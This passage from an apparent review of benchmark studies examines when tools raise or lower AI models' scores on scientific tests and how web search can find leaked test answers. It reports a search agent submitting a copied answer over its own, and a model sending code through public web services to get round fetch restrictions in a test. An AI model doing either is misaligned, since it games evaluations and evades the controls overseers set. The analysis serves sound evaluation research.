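| GPT-5.5 | 41.3% | 48.9% | +7.6 | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 41.8% | 47.8% | +6.1 | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.9% | 40.8% | +5.9 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38.6% | 43.5% | +4.9 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.7% | 52.7% | +4.0 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.4% | 48.1% | +3.8 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 47.0% | +1.9 | 40% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 54.5% | +1.3 | 50% |
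| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 56.1% | +1.2 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 53.8% | +0.1 | 49% |

All eleven models did better with tools, but the three that scored highest without them gained least. The correlation between a model's score without tools and its gain is about −0.86. Chance accounts for a little of this, because a model that happens to score low without tools will appear to gain more. But the scores without tools span 20 points, far more than chance would produce on 1,116 questions.

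Han and colleagues warn that the two runs may have used different interfaces. For GPT-5.5, the surviving records don't show whether the reasoning setting was the same in both. Another stored set of its answers has 477 correct instead of 461, and using that set as the baseline would reduce its gain from 7.6 points to 6.2. Differences of this size could account for the whole gain of the top three models.

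Han and colleagues provide better evidence that tools helped overall. They looked at every question that a model got right in one run and wrong in the other. An AI model judged whether a tool had played a real part in each change, and experts checked its judgement against the logs. Across all eleven models, 1,150 answers changed from wrong to right and 681 from right to wrong. Tools played a part in 708 of the corrections and 250 of the losses, a ratio of nearly three to one. They played no part in the other 442 corrections and 431 losses, an almost even split that we would expect from ordinary variation between runs.

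Almost half of the corrections that involved tools came from looking up a fact, 37% from using code to analyse an image, and only 4% from a calculation. For this kind of question, tools seem to help mainly by supplying information.

The balance differs between models. Tools played a part in only 4 of Gemini 4 Argon's 58 corrections and 1 of its 45 losses. They therefore account for 3 of its net gain of 13 questions, and this small gain is probably mostly due to chance or a difference in set-up.

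### Why stronger models gained less

The effect of tools depends on three numbers:

tool gain = (1 − N) × f − N × h.

N is the share of tasks that the model solves without tools, f is the share of its failures that tools fix, and h is the share of its successes that tools turn into failures. A stronger model has a higher N, which leaves fewer failures to fix and more successes to lose, so it gains less from tools even if f and h stay the same.

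We can estimate these numbers on SEE by counting only the changes in which tools played a part. Qwen3.8 Flash solved 38% of the questions without tools in the pair of runs that the experts examined. Tools fixed about 18% of its failures and spoiled about 10% of its successes:

0.62 × 0.18 − 0.38 × 0.10 ≈ 0.07, or 7 points.

GPT-6 Astra solved 54% without tools. Tools fixed about 8% of its failures and spoiled about 3% of its successes, for a gain of about 2 points. (Its measured gain was only 0.1 points, because the changes that didn't involve tools included 11 corrections and 32 losses.)

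Astra started from a higher score than Flash, and tools fixed a smaller share of its failures. Either difference alone would have roughly halved Flash's gain. A model that started at Astra's 54% but had Flash's rates of fixed failures and spoiled successes would gain about 3 points, and one that started at Flash's 38% with Astra's rates would gain just under 4.

The types of error may explain why tools fixed fewer of Astra's failures. Faulty inference makes up about half of the errors of the three strongest models, compared with 36% to 40% for the other eight. Search can supply a missing fact and code can measure a peak, but neither stops a model from claiming more than the experiment supports. As models improve, the errors that tools can fix seem to disappear first. The percentages are approximate because AI models classified the errors before experts reviewed them, and a single answer can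 go wrong in several ways.

On SciAgentBench, by contrast, the correlation between a model's score without tools and its gain from using them is weakly positive, at about 0.35. GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 had the two highest scores without tools and still gained 9 to 10 points, while Pixtral, the weakest model, scored slightly lower with tools. SciAgentBench's specialised tools require more skill than a web search, and a weak model may not be able to use them well enough to benefit.

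### Why the gain can shrink at both ends

The same formula applies to each difficulty level if N, f and h refer to the tasks at that level. Suppose that tools never make a correct answer wrong, so only N and f matter. If a model solves 90% of easy tasks alone and tools fix half of its failures, the gain is 5 points. If it solves 50% of medium tasks alone and tools fix 40% of its failures, the gain is 20 points. If it solves 10% of hard tasks alone and tools fix only 5% of its failures, because most come from poor planning, the gain is 4.5 points.

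Tools help little at the easy level because scores without them are already close to 100%. They also help little at the hard level, where scores have plenty of room to rise, because tools don't address the cause of the failures.

If the hard tasks were hard only because the model lacked a fact it could look up, tools might fix 60% of the failures, for a gain of 54 points. Whether the gain grows with difficulty therefore depends on what makes the higher levels hard.

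The results of *How to "train" a surgeon?* (2026) look like the hard end of the invented example. The paper tests models on difficult questions about scenes from operations. It gives them the same task instructions with and without tools, so the comparison is more closely matched than the one on SEE. For three of the models, it reports seven measures each, such as how well they identify the surgical instruments in a picture. With tools, 17 of the 21 scores improved, and the changes ranged from −5.7 to +16.5 points. But 17 of the 21 scores were still below 10 with tools. Lingshu-32B's score for detecting instruments rose from 0.4 to 10.1 out of 100, which is only a small part of the possible improvement.

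### Levels based on missing information

Some benchmark designers define difficulty by how much a model needs tools. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) does this for general tasks in 18 simulated environments. To check the levels, six models attempted 2,700 test tasks without tools. On average, they solved 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones.

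The room for improvement therefore grows from 31 points at the easy level to 46 and then 85. If tools fixed half of the failures at every level, the gain would rise from about 15 points to 23 and then 42. But the designers meant the hard tasks to require tools, so a growing gain would mainly confirm that they built the levels as intended.

Testing models without tools would be useful for scientific benchmarks, because it shows whether the difficulty levels still separate easier tasks from harder ones and how much they depend on the model. Qwen3-32B solved 69% of the medium tasks without tools, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B solved 25%. Tools would often be convenient but unnecessary for the larger model at that level.

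On LABBench2's figure questions, tools almost certainly helped GPT-5.2 more when the task was harder. When the model was given the image, its published scores suggest that tools added roughly 10 to 14 points. When it had to find the paper itself, its best score fell to 43%. Most of those 43 points probably came from tools, because without them the model would have had to remember or guess a detail from one figure in one paper.

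How much a tool helps depends on both how much information is missing and whether the tool can find it. This is probably why web search helped Gemini 3 Pro four times as much on SciExplore's paper tasks as on its database tasks, though both leave out the information the model needs.

### Levels based on the number of steps

SciAgentBench does not report scores without tools for each difficulty level. But the gain from tools can't exceed the score with tools, so the average gain at level 3 is at most 16.4 points.

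Within that limit, the published averages are consistent with almost any split of the overall gain across levels. If the models solved no level 3 tasks without tools, practically all of the gain would come from level 3. If they solved 16% of those tasks without tools, practically all of it would come from levels 1 and 2. We therefore can't tell from the fall in scores between level 1 and level 3 whether tools help more or less with longer tasks.

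*SciToolAgent-Evo* reports OpenSciToolBench results for seven methods at each of four levels, but they don't fill this gap, because even the methods named "Direct" and "CoT" (chain of thought, meaning written reasoning) use tools. In both, the model plans a whole chain of tool calls in advance, and a program then carries it out. With ReAct, the model sees the result of each call before it chooses the next.

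Seeing each result, as in ReAct, helped Gemini 3 Flash but not GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini 3 Flash answered 48.7% of questions correctly with ReAct and 39.7% when it planned the chain in advance with written reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini answered 45.3% correctly with ReAct and 52.2% with advance planning. How a model uses its tools can therefore change its score by more than the average gain from having tools on SciAgentBench or SEE.

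The results by level do show how the benefit of better tool use changes with difficulty. The paper introduces an agent of the same name, which records tool chains that worked on earlier tasks. Before looking for a tool, the agent writes a short description of what the tool should do. The next table compares its answer accuracy with ReAct's.

| Model and method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
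|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct | 71.3% | 54.2% | 25.9% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, new agent | 83.5% | 75.3% | 56.3% | 32.9% |
| Difference | +12.2 | +21.1 | +30.4 | +13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ReAct | 72.1% | 53.7% | 36.5% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, new agent | 82.2% | 79.7% | 65.1% | 33.6% |
| Difference | +10.1 | +26.0 | +28.6 | +9.9 |

For both models, the difference is largest at level 3 and much smaller at levels 1 and 4, as in the invented example. At level 1, ReAct already got more than 70% right, which leaves less room for improvement. At level 4, even the new agent chose the right chain of tools for only about 36% of tasks. The tools it needed were available in principle, but it couldn't plan the analysis well enough to use them.

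The comparison somewhat favours the new agent, which first practised on 539 other tasks from the same benchmark. Without that practice, the GPT-5.4-mini version solved 14.5% of the level 4 tasks, fewer than ReAct did. Its advantage at the hardest level seems to come from having seen similar problems.

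## Why do tools sometimes make answers worse?

The first broad evidence that tools can lower a scientific agent's score came from chemistry. Earlier tests of chemistry agents covered few tasks, 14 for ChemCrow and six for Coscientist. *ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) compared a new agent that had 29 tools with the same language models working alone, on more than a thousand problems. The table shows four of its 14 specialised tasks and all three sets of general questions.

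| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the product of a reaction | 12.0% | 78.0% | 22.0% | 80.0% |
| Propose ingredients for a product | 0.0% | 42.0% | 0.0% | 42.0% |
| Turn a SMILES string into a name | 0.0% | 70.0% | 2.0% | 70.0% |
| Predict a drug's side effects | 44.0% | 70.0% | 62.0% | 68.0% |
| School and college questions (MMLU) | 80.5% | 71.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
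| College calculations (SciBench) | 60.7% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| Graduate questions (GPQA) | 40.5% | 33.8% | 52.3% | 45.9% |

Tools raised every score on the specialised tasks and lowered five of the six scores on general questions. A chemistry expert reviewed the GPT-4o agent's errors. On the specialised tasks, more than 99% of the 102 errors came from the tools, mostly neural networks that predicted the wrong result. On the MMLU questions, more than 90% of the 64 errors were in reasoning. The agent's overall method was sound, but it used a wrong fact, overlooked a condition, or analysed the question correctly and then picked the wrong option.

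Yu and colleagues suggest two causes. The model has to choose tools and interpret their output while solving the problem, and the output may conflict with the model's existing knowledge. The expert's analysis can't confirm either cause, because it covers only the agent's failures. GPT-4o got about 20% of the MMLU questions wrong without tools and 29% with them, so most of the 64 errors might have happened anyway.

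Later results fit the same split between specialised and general questions. All 19 models on SciAgentBench did better in chemistry with tools, but that benchmark offers specialised tools and leaves out questions that leading models mostly get right. Tools have again lowered scores on exam questions. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B web search, code execution and a file reader. Its score rose from 4.8% to 15.2% on GAIA, where most questions need tools, but fell from 44.9% to 39.9% on GPQA. They blame the drop on searches that displaced correct knowledge.

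### Giving up a correct answer

*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this displacement directly. It tested three fairly small models on multiple-choice questions, with Python and Wikipedia as tools, and measured the probability the model gave each option before and after each tool use.

One question asks for the number of ways to choose 82 things from 85. The options include the number 98,770, the equivalent expression C(85,3), and a statement that both are right. Before using a tool, the model gave the "both" option a 99% probability. It then ran Python, which correctly reported that both expressions equal 98,770. The model switched to the option with only the number, on the grounds that a single value was more direct, and gave that wrong answer a 99% probability.

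Zhao and colleagues describe such changes with a simple model of belief. It uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 for a probability of 50% and grow as the probability approaches 100%. If w is the weight that the language model gives to the tool's evidence, from 0 to 1, then

new log-odds = old log-odds + w × (tool log-odds − old log-odds).

Suppose the tool's evidence supports the right answer with a probability of 70%, and the model gives that evidence a weight of one half. If the model initially gave the right answer a probability of 30%, the evidence raises it to 50%, but if the model started at 95%, the evidence lowers it to 87%. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under this weighting rule, the best weight is zero whenever the model's belief in the right answer is at least as strong as the support it can expect from the tool.

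An agent can't act on the proof, because applying it requires knowing which answer is right. A model can also assign 95% probability to a wrong answer, which makes the tool's evidence especially important.

The measurements match the prediction. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, using a tool raised the probability of the right answer by 17 points on average. But in the 16% of cases where the model's belief was stronger than the tool's typical support, the probability fell by 11 points, and 15.2% of answers went from right to wrong, compared with 0.5% in the other cases.

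Part of this contrast is inevitable, since a model that starts out nearly certain of the right answer can hardly improve. To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues kept each case's starting belief but shuffled the changes in belief among cases of similar difficulty from the same dataset. The probability of the right answer still fell from above 50% to below it in 10.2% of the strong-belief cases in the shuffled data, compared with 15.3% in the real data. So perhaps two-thirds of the harm is due to the starting beliefs, and a third needs another explanation.

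An experiment on wording gives more direct evidence. Zhao and colleagues took cases in which a tool had led a model astray, although the model could answer correctly and with high confidence. They extracted the misleading clue from each one and put the same text into four different prompts, with all tools switched off. Averaged over the three models, the clue overturned the right answer this often:

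- 49.8% of the time when the prompt presented it as a tool's output
- 44.1% when it was background context
- 69.2% when the prompt had the model reflect on it
- 19.1% when it was a tool's output with a warning not to give it too much weight.

The clue was the same each time, so the differences come from how the prompt presented it. They don't suggest that models defer especially to tools, because the clue did almost as much damage when presented as ordinary context, and more when the model reflected on it. The rates are also far higher than an ordinary user would see, because the experiment used only cases that had already gone wrong once.

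The models' confidence is a poor warning sign of error. When the tool's evidence was irrelevant or contradictory, the models still gave 98% of their wrong answers a probability of at least 80%.

### Choosing between two answers

The remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose, CASE, runs the model both with and without tools and compares how settled the two answers are. For K options with probabilities p₁ to p_K, the certainty of a run is

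c = 1 − H / ln K, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K).

With four options, a run that puts 97% on one option and 1% on each of the others has a certainty of 0.88. A run split evenly between two options has a certainty of 0.5. CASE counts each run's answer as a vote, weighted by the run's certainty. If the two sides disagree and the budget allows more runs, CASE takes the next run from the losing side.

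On one question about fractions, the run with tools got 0.625 from Python but then chose a wrong option, with its probability split among the options. The run without tools put almost all of its probability on the right option, so CASE chose that one.

With one run with tools and one without, CASE scored 2 to 4 points higher than choosing at random between their answers when they disagreed. It kept 60% to 81% of the answers that only the run without tools got right, and 51% to 71% of those that only the run with tools got right, so it doesn't simply always choose the answer produced without tools. On GPQA, however, it did no better overall than an existing method based on confidence. It also needs at least two runs per question and a fixed list of options, and open-ended scientific tasks have no such list.

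### Computing instead of arguing

A tool can also weaken the reasoning behind an answer, even when the answer is correct. For example, the expression n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39. A model with a code interpreter could quickly check those 40 cases with working code and wrongly conclude that the expression always gives a prime. At n = 40, it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

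Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, looked for this habit in seven models. They tested the models with and without a code interpreter on 1,000 competition mathematics problems for which code is useful but not enough. Average final-answer accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with the interpreter, mostly because of gains by two models, o4-mini (up 19.3 points) and Claude Opus 4 (up 12.5).

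The comparison of reasoning included only solutions with correct final answers. GPT-5, acting as a judge, chose the solution with fewer errors from each pair, and on average it chose the one written without code 52.4% of the time. Solutions written with code left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solution, compared with 46.2% for those written without it. With code, algebra and arithmetic errors became less common, while logic errors and unsupported assumptions became more common in nearly every model.

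The average effect on reasoning is small, and not every model shows it. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions with code 58.6% of the time, and o4-mini's about half the time. The judge was also one of the seven models tested. Reasoning looked worse in solutions with more tool calls, but harder problems probably lead to both more calls and weaker arguments.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read the 70 solutions that their measures marked as most suspicious, and found that code had replaced necessary reasoning in 54% of them. This confirms that the problem exists, but we can infer little from it about how common the problem is among ordinary solutions.

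A benchmark that grades only the final answer would count all this as a gain from tools, and for some purposes it is. An engineer who needs a number may not care how the model found it. But the missing argument matters to a scientist who has to know whether a result holds beyond the cases the code checked.

Telling the model to treat code only as a hint improved its arguments but made its answers less accurate. With GPT-4.1, the judge preferred the new solutions to the ordinary ones with code 52.7% of the time, but correct answers fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues got better results by training GPT-4.1 on pairs of solutions with the same answer, teaching it to prefer the one that explained the reasoning over the one that relied on code. The judge then preferred its solutions 58.2% of the time, and accuracy rose slightly to 27.6%.

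### Getting stuck

Some agents never reach an answer. On SciAgentBench, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 tool calls per task and solved 23.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and solved 41.3%. Shen and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the largest twisting force that a steel rod inside an aluminium tube can bear. The agent calculated the stiffness of each part in four calls, then the stress in each part under a small trial force in two more. It only had to divide the force between the two parts and scale it up until one of them reached its permitted stress. Instead, it repeated the same two stress calculations with the same inputs until it hit the limit of 50 rounds.

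Shen and colleagues examined 6,617 failed tool calls to see what agents did next. The figures are for the median model:

- It changed its next action after 32.9% of errors.
- When it called the same tool with different inputs, the new call worked 6.6% of the time.
- When it switched to another tool or approach, that worked 15.3% of the time.
- It avoided repeating the identical failed call 35.7% of the time.

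The first and last figures measure almost the same thing. After nearly two-thirds of errors, the median model repeated the same request and got another error. The two middle figures show that even when models noticed an error, most of their attempted repairs failed.

Across models, the number of tool calls has only a weak negative correlation with success (−0.18), which doesn't show that extra calls do harm. An agent that can't solve a task will probably keep trying, so the failure may cause the extra calls. *PRUNETIR* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics and then tested whether failed calls were part of the cause. Qwen3-8B made an average of 2.0 failed calls on competition problems it answered correctly and 14.6 on those it answered incorrectly. Most errors that it fixed took only a few turns, and errors that lasted longer tended to stay unfixed.

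PRUNETIR changes the harness without changing the model. Once the model fixes a failed call, the harness deletes the failed attempts from the model's context. If two further attempts also fail, the harness deletes all the failed attempts and restarts the model from the point before the error. After two such restarts, it prompts the model to continue without tools for a while.

These changes raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, from 62.1% to 72.7%, averaged over 32 runs. Tool calls fell from 7.7 to 4.2 per problem. The model and tool stayed the same, so the way the harness had handled errors was lowering the score by about 10 points. Some of the improvement may come from the fresh starts, which give the model another chance at the problem, and some from removing the old error messages.

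### How a small gain hides large changes

A model's score can rise with tools despite all these losses, because the tool gain is the number of answers repaired minus the number spoiled. The SEE benchmark of experimental images shows how much the two can offset each other. The last two columns of the next table count only the changes in which Han and colleagues found that a tool played a real part.

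| Model | Repaired | Spoiled | Net change | Repaired by tools | Spoiled by tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 127 | 42 | +85 | 103 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 113 | 68 | +45 | 101 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80 | 38 | +42 | 24 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95 | 74 | +21 | 24 | 15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64 | 50 | +14 | 48 | 21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 52 | +1 | 42 | 20 |

Tools gave GPT-6 Astra a net gain of one correct answer out of 1,116 questions, but 105 of its answers changed between right and wrong. Always picking the better of its answers with and without tools would give a score of 58.4% instead of 53.8%. No real method could do that well, and some of the changes are chance variation between runs, but the difference shows why it may be worth learning when to ignore a tool.

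Most of Astra's other changes, in which tools played no part, were losses, and chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split. Something else about the run with tools may have lowered the score, such as a different interface or the calling procedure itself, which had a large negative effect in the calculator experiments of *Are Tools All We Need?*.

Han and colleagues also sorted 247 of the answers that tools made worse by what went wrong. In 48% of them, the model misjudged how much weight to give the tool's evidence relative to the experiment in the question, often by relying too much on search results. This resembles the loss of correct beliefs that Zhao and colleagues measured. In 25%, the model chose an unsuitable action, such as the wrong way to process an image, and in 17% it misread the tool's output or made a mistake in its code. Only 11% came from endless repetition or a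 failure to stop. Getting stuck seems to be a smaller problem for these models than for the older ones on SciAgentBench, although SEE's questions need fewer steps.

### Can training remove the problem?

All this evidence may reflect faults in particular models and harnesses that better training will remove. Shen and colleagues' training experiment gives this explanation some support. They trained two models on scientific tool use. The larger, SciAgent-8B, makes fewer tool calls than the original Qwen3-VL-8B, and its success rate with tools is 30.1%, up from 23.4% before training. Nearly all of the improvement was on longer tasks. The success rate rose from 7.0% to 20.3% at level 3, but by only about one percentage point at level 1.

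The examples of recovering from errors seem to have helped, since a version trained without them reached 26.6%. This fits the idea that models get stuck partly because most are trained on few examples of a failed scientific calculation followed by a successful repair.

Training didn't remove the fault entirely, though. SciAgent-8B still failed about 70% of the tasks, and the agent that looped until round 50 in the steel rod run was, judging by the run's label, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B. The grading may also have been lenient. In an example that Shen and colleagues use to show the benefit of training, the trained model gives the permitted loads for the two directions of a force in the opposite order from the reference answer, and the grader marks it correct.

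The harness matters too, as Żywot and colleagues' results on GPQA show. In the table, "thinking" marks the runs with the main model in thinking mode. In the last column, the main model plans the work and passes each job to a helper model with its own tool.

| Model | No tools | Tools used directly | Tools used by helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.9% | 39.9% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 50.0% | 45.5% | 58.6% |
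| Qwen3-32B | 53.5% | 47.0% | – |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 61.1% | 60.1% | – |

Thinking raised every score. It also reduced the larger model's loss from using tools directly, from 6.5 points to 1.0, but the smaller model's loss only fell from 5.0 points to 4.5. Changing the harness as well turned the smaller model's loss into a gain of 8.6 points. That harness also keeps a short summary of progress for the main model, which might help even without tools. Still, these results suggest that tools don't inevitably harm answers to exam questions.

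The results for 2026 models on SEE support the reply less. The newest OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, spoiled 21 and 20 answers with tools, compared with 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they also repaired fewer. GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 2.3 answers with tools for each one it spoiled and Astra repaired 2.1, compared with 2.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.4 for the older GPT-5.5. These ratios give no sign that newer models have become better at telling good tool evidence from bad, though they rest on small counts, and Han and colleagues didn't use the same AI model to make the first judgement in every case. The newer models may just change their answers less often in either direction.

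## When does web search find the test's answers instead of helping to work them out?

A search tool can turn a wrong answer into a right one by finding a fact that the model lacked, or by finding the test itself. Benchmark designers often put their questions and answers online so that other researchers can use them, and an agent that searches for the wording of a question may come across a copy. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, define this kind of contamination as a retrieval step that turns up clues to an answer because the material derives from the test. (The paper is separate from SEE, whose first author is also called Han.)

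Whether a search has found the test's answer or helped to work it out depends on whether the page or the question came first. Suppose a question writer takes a fact from an obscure paper. An agent that finds the paper has done the research the question calls for, while an agent that finds a blog post quoting the question and its answer has only copied. Both answers are scored as correct and add to the measured gain from tools.

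Search-time contamination distorts the gain from tools more than a model having seen the answers in training does. Answers remembered from training can raise the scores both with and without tools, so much of their effect cancels out when we subtract one score from the other. Answers found by searching raise only the score with tools, so their whole effect is counted in the gain.

### How often agents found the answers

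In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI, which helped create Humanity's Last Exam, tested three Perplexity search agents on the exam and two other benchmarks, SimpleQA and GPQA. SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, which each agent answered four times. The team counted an attempt as contaminated if the agent had retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models.

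| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

In one logged run, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, compared it with the one in the copy, and submitted the copy's answer instead.

The detection method is crude. A short program checks whether a page's web address contains both "huggingface" and a string such as "hle", for Humanity's Last Exam. It would miss a copy under another name, and it would flag a dataset about athletes, because "athletes" contains "hle". The published code is also case-sensitive, so unless an earlier step converts addresses to lowercase, it would miss a copy named "SimpleQA". This might explain some of the low rates on that test.

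On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro's accuracy was over 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest, and Deep Research's was about 20 points higher. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15 points. For Sonar Pro, which had 84 contaminated questions, a drop of that size is about 13 questions. The agents could answer some of the questions without Hugging Face, which partly explains why the drop wasn't larger. The program that flags contaminated questions also checks only the web address, so in some cases the agent may not have seen the answer.

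These rates are for one company's agents in mid-2025. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face. The researchers suspect that those companies' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

### Five search conditions

Copies can also appear on other sites, in papers that quote example questions or in blog posts about the test. Han and colleagues ran the agents in five conditions to estimate how much other sources contribute.

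| Condition | What the agent can search | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The whole web | The starting point for the other comparisons |
| No search | Nothing | Against the default, the total effect of search |
| Hugging Face blocked | Every other site | Against the default, what Hugging Face contributes |
| Only Hugging Face | That site alone | Against no search, what Hugging Face can supply by itself |
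| Date cutoff | Pages from before the test's release | Against the default, what later pages contribute |

Search roughly tripled Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam and more than doubled its score on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of the gain. The date cutoff also lowered scores on both tests, especially Deep Research's score on the exam, but they stayed well above the scores without search.

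The agents therefore got some of their help from pages published after the tests came out. Some of these pages may contain copies or discussions of the questions, but others may be new research that helps legitimately. Because the date filter relies on the dates that websites attach to their pages, it can let through a recent copy with no date and leave out an old paper. The drop in score could therefore be larger or smaller than the effect of contamination.

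The condition without search has a weakness too. Han and colleagues created it by giving the agent an empty list of permitted sites. An agent built around searching may keep trying and get nothing back, as with a placeholder tool, and do worse than the same model in an ordinary chat. The comparison would then overstate the total effect of search.

Scores on GPQA hardly changed in any of the five conditions. Han and colleagues conclude that the models could solve most of its questions from their own knowledge. GPQA's designers also called it "Google-proof" because they meant its questions to be hard to answer by searching.

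Finding a copy of the test with its answers should still help, though, and blocking Hugging Face did lower Deep Research's accuracy on its contaminated GPQA questions. The effect is too small to see in the overall score, since a 15-point drop on 4.15% of attempts would lower the total by only 0.6 points. Comparing contaminated with uncontaminated questions doesn't reveal the effect either, perhaps because agents search more widely on hard questions and so find more copies of those questions. The contaminated questions would then be harder than average, which would offset the benefit of the copies.

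### How much of a gain copies could explain

The effect of the copies on a whole test is the share of contaminated questions multiplied by the change in accuracy on them. For Humanity's Last Exam, this gives

0.0336 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points.

Copies on Hugging Face therefore account for little of a large search gain. If Deep Research had scored only 5% without search and three times that with it, the gain would be 10 points, and the copies would account for a twentieth of it.

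Copies elsewhere could add more, and we can calculate how common they would have to be. A copy can raise the score only on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong. If a model solves a share N of the questions without tools and finds answers to a share c of them, copies can add at most

c × (1 − N),

assuming that it finds copies equally often for questions it can and can't solve.

Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model from September 2026, scored 60.9% on the exam without tools and 65.0% with them. If it found answers as often as the Perplexity agents did, online copies of the answers could add at most 0.034 × 39.1, or 1.3 points. For copies to account for the whole 4.1-point gain, the model would have to find answers to 4.1 / 39.1, or about 10%, of the questions, which is three times the rate Han and colleagues measured. Anthropic had also blocked the copies it knew about. The required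 share would be lower if the model found copies mainly for questions it couldn't solve, in which case finding copies for 4.1% of the questions would be enough.

Even half a point can matter in deciding which model is best. With tools, Fable 5.1 scored only 0.3 points higher than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released five months earlier. If one model found a few more copies than the other, their order could change.

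### Paired scores on Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam*, the paper that introduced the exam, describes multiple-choice and short-answer questions written by subject experts from around the world. The questions cover dozens of subjects, including mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences. Each answer is easy to check but should not be quick to find online, so a large gain from web search would be surprising.

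Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* collects scores with tools because the official leaderboard leaves them out. Scores for the same model with and without tools usually come from its developer. The table gives four such pairs for Anthropic's models. The pair for Mythos Preview is from its launch in April 2026, and the other three are from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, a document about the model's abilities and safety.

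| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | +7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | +7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | +6.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | +4.1 |

The scores span 4.3 points without tools but only 1.4 with them. The models were also tested under different set-ups. Fable 5.1 was limited to 1 million tokens in both conditions, with no condensing of earlier text, while Mythos Preview had 3 million tokens with tools. Fable 5.1's two runs are therefore better matched to each other, but the lower limit may have reduced its score with tools.

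The model behind a score can also vary from question to question. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for subjects such as biology and chemistry. When these safeguards flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer it instead. This happened in about 8% of the tasks that Artificial Analysis ran for its overall index, mostly on scientific questions, including some from Humanity's Last Exam.

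Without a substitute model, the safeguards lower the score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions and scored 53%. If the refusals counted as failures, the model got 53 / 0.91, or 58%, of the remaining questions right, close to the 57.8% Anthropic reports. Safeguards could also affect a comparison of scores with and without tools, since a web page about a dangerous chemical might trigger a refusal that the question alone would not.

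Testers also use different graders and sets of questions. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to mark the answers of both Mythos Preview and Fable 5.1, while Han and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini. They also left out 121 questions that Deep Research failed to answer, so its scores cover 2,379 questions. These differences make it risky to compare one developer's score with another's. They largely cancel out within a pair of runs, but only if the tester treats both runs the same way.

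### Blocking known copies

Anthropic blocks the search and page-fetching tools from sites known to discuss the exam. The blocklist for Fable 5.1 has more than 70 entries, which suggests that material from the exam has spread widely. It includes Hugging Face and several mirror sites, homework-help sites, two posts on X, a page on a shopping site and the exam's own paper in *Nature*. Han and colleagues looked for copies only on Hugging Face, so their contamination rate of about 3% is probably an underestimate.

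The list also includes web archives, translation services and code search engines, because an agent can use these to read a page without visiting the original site. In internal tests, Anthropic found another way around its restrictions. If the page-fetching tool accepted any address the model wrote, the model could send its own code to public web services, which would run the code outside the test environment and make web requests for the model. The tool now opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as those in search results or in links on pages the model has read.

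A blocklist covers only the sites someone thought to include. Zoom AI's leaderboard, for example, runs on a Hugging Face domain that Anthropic's list doesn't include. A table of scores is harmless, but someone could put a copy of the questions on the same domain. Readers can also use the published list to look for the answers, but outsiders need it to check what Anthropic blocked.

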